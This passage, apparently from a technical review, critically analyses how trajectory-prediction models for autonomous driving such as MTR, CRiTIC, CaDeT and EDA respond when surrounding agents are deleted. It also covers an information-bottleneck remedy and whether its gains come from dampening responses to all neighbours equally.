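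The table compares models trained to predict only the recording car. In a scene with 40 neighbours per agent, keeping 4% of the possible links leaves each agent with fewer than two neighbours on average, and keeping 20% leaves it with eight.

| Model | Original minADE (m) | minADE after deletion (m) | Abs(Δ) (m) | Relative sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.339 | 0.360 | 0.073 | 21.5% |
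| CRiTIC, 20% of links | 0.362 | 0.380 | 0.058 | 16.0% |
| CRiTIC, 4% of links | 0.389 | 0.399 | 0.039 | 9.9% |
| CaDeT | 0.253 | 0.254 | 0.026 | 10% |

Cutting links made CRiTIC more stable but less accurate. MTR still had a lower average error than CRiTIC after agents were deleted from the scenes, so CRiTIC's stability gave it no advantage on that measure. The researchers acknowledge the trade-off and note that a model with no links would score 100% for robustness but would not be desirable.

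They also compared versions with and without the network that finds the links, this time training on other agents as well as the recording car. Adding this network and the reconstruction task lowered relative sensitivity from 23.6% to 15.4% but raised the prediction error (minADE) from 0.385 to 0.395 metres. They say that a model without these restrictions gains a little performance "by overfitting to" spurious features. But the gain was on validation scenes, which points to a shortcut rather than overfitting. The unrestricted model could also have gained by using relevant agents whose links the network had cut in the restricted one.

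CRiTIC was about as accurate as MTR on the main Waymo benchmark, with a test-set minADE of 0.603 metres compared with 0.605 for MTR.

CRiTIC's links do seem to identify causal agents better than chance. The researchers compared the links with the human labels using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. CRiTIC scored 0.37, while a random ranking would score about 0.13, roughly the share of agents that are causal. Part of the difference may come from distance alone, because causal agents tend to be closer.

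The model also remained less sensitive than the earlier models when the researchers turned every link back on, so training had changed how it used its neighbours, beyond the effect of blocking some of them. The researchers think its attention had learned to follow the graph, but training with noise might equally have made it less sensitive to all agents. Deleting the causal agents would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers do not report that test.

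CRiTIC's error rose less than MTR's in unfamiliar scenes, but more than half of that difference came from CRiTIC doing worse in familiar ones. On INTERACTION, a dataset from 11 locations, moving to unfamiliar locations and types of scene raised MTR's average error from 0.14 to 0.42 metres and CRiTIC's from 0.19 to 0.39. CRiTIC's increase was 29% smaller, at 0.20 metres compared with 0.28. In the unfamiliar scenes, its average error was only 7% lower than MTR's, and its error at the end of the path was the same.

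### Limiting the information from neighbours

Jost and colleagues tried a remedy that they could add to existing models, called a conditional information bottleneck. It compresses what the model has learned about the surrounding agents before combining it with the lanes and the target. The aim is to minimise

$$-I(Y;T \mid X_2) + \beta\, I(X_1;T \mid X_2)$$

where $X_1$ is the information about surrounding agents, $X_2$ is the target's own motion, $T$ is the compressed version of $X_1$, and $Y$ is the future path. $I$ measures shared information in bits. The first term rewards information that helps to predict the path beyond what the target's own motion already reveals. The second charges for everything that passes through, at a price of $\beta$ per bit.

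Suppose passing on whether a neighbour is braking takes one bit and provides 0.3 bits of information about the target's path. Passing it on lowers the total if $\beta$ is below 0.3 and raises it if $\beta$ is above 0.3.

The bottleneck therefore keeps information that is useful for prediction, which can include shortcuts. It might still weaken the kerb shortcut, because lane information enters after the bottleneck and is not penalised, so training favours using the map to locate the road. Deleting only parked cars would test this, but the researchers deleted only the labelled causal and non-causal groups.

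They trained each version of MTR and EDA five times. The table gives the relative sensitivity to each deletion, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Model | Causal agents deleted | Non-causal agents deleted |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 61.7% ± 6.3 | 12.7% ± 1.7 |
| MTR with bottleneck | 58.1% ± 1.0 | 11.6% ± 0.3 |
| EDA | 72.7% ± 1.5 | 17.0% ± 0.4 |
| EDA with bottleneck | 65.6% ± 4.7 | 14.8% ± 0.7 |

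The drops for MTR are small enough to be due to chance, while those for EDA are clearer. Both models also became slightly more accurate on ordinary scenes. MTR's minADE fell from 0.673 to 0.664 metres, and EDA's fell from 0.654 to 0.640 metres.

The bottleneck did not help MTR to identify the causal agents. Causal agents were no more likely to improve the forecast than before, non-causal agents still helped or harmed about as often as chance would predict, and separately trained copies still disagreed. The size of some contributions did show some sign of better use of neighbours. Causal agents that helped all five copies lowered the negative log-likelihood by about 3 on average with the bottleneck, compared with about 0.5 without it. Non-causal agents that harmed every copy raised it by less than 3.5, down from more than 4.

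The researchers also repeated their comparison with the bottleneck in place, giving the model all neighbours, none, or only the helpful ones. In the next table, the benefit of neighbours is how much the minADE falls when the model receives all of them instead of none. The harm is how much further it would fall if the model received only the helpful ones. Each cell gives the figure without the bottleneck first, then with it.

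| Model | Benefit of neighbours (m) | Harm from unhelpful neighbours (m) |
|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 0.063 / 0.067 | 0.092 / 0.065 |
| LAformer | 0.076 / 0.047 | 0.066 / 0.061 |
| MTR | 0.193 / 0.172 | 0.005 / 0.000 |
| EDA | 0.168 / 0.171 | 0.006 / 0.002 |
| BeTop | 0.233 / 0.223 | 0.076 / 0.081 |

A method that corrected the models' reliance on irrelevant agents would reduce the harm and keep the benefit. QEANet comes closest. With the bottleneck, LAformer lost over a third of the benefit but little of the harm, and its ordinary error rose from 0.948 to 0.985 metres. Its sensitivity to random noise in the recorded tracks fell to about a third of what it was, so that measure alone would make LAformer look like the bottleneck's greatest success.

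In Jost and colleagues' figures, the benefit of neighbours fell by 11% for MTR and hardly changed for EDA. They write, however, that it increased for both models, and take this as a sign that the models use neighbours more selectively.

### How much of the improvement is dampening

The two deletion tests allow a rough estimate of how much of the bottleneck's benefit came from weakening the model's response to every neighbour equally. In EDA, the response to deleting causal agents fell by about 10%. If the response to non-causal agents had fallen by the same share, sensitivity to them would have dropped from 17.0% to 15.3%. It actually dropped to 14.8%. Equal weakening would therefore explain about three quarters of the improvement in EDA and, by the same calculation, two thirds of it in MTR. The rest might reflect better selection of agents, but it is small compared with the variation between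 training runs.

A weaker response can be appropriate if the model was overreacting. But in simulated crowds, where each person's true influence was known, Rahimi and colleagues found that AutoBot often reacted too little to the people who mattered, and dampening its responses would make that worse.

The bottleneck mostly dampens the response to neighbours. CRiTIC selects neighbours better than chance, but much of its stability comes with lower accuracy. CaDeT is the most likely to have corrected some of its reliance on irrelevant agents, since it became both more stable and more accurate, but this is a guess without a test that deletes causal agents. The labels used to delete the non-causal agents would make that test possible.

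Even if a training change clearly made models rely less on irrelevant agents, that would not show that overfitting caused the reliance. None of these studies reports whether the change narrowed the gap between training and validation error, or whether models with a narrower gap became less sensitive to perturbation. Researchers could test this by saving checkpoints throughout training, with and without the change, and comparing the sensitivity of checkpoints that have the same validation error. If the change works only by preventing overfitting, stopping ordinary training at the lowest validation error should give much of the same benefit.
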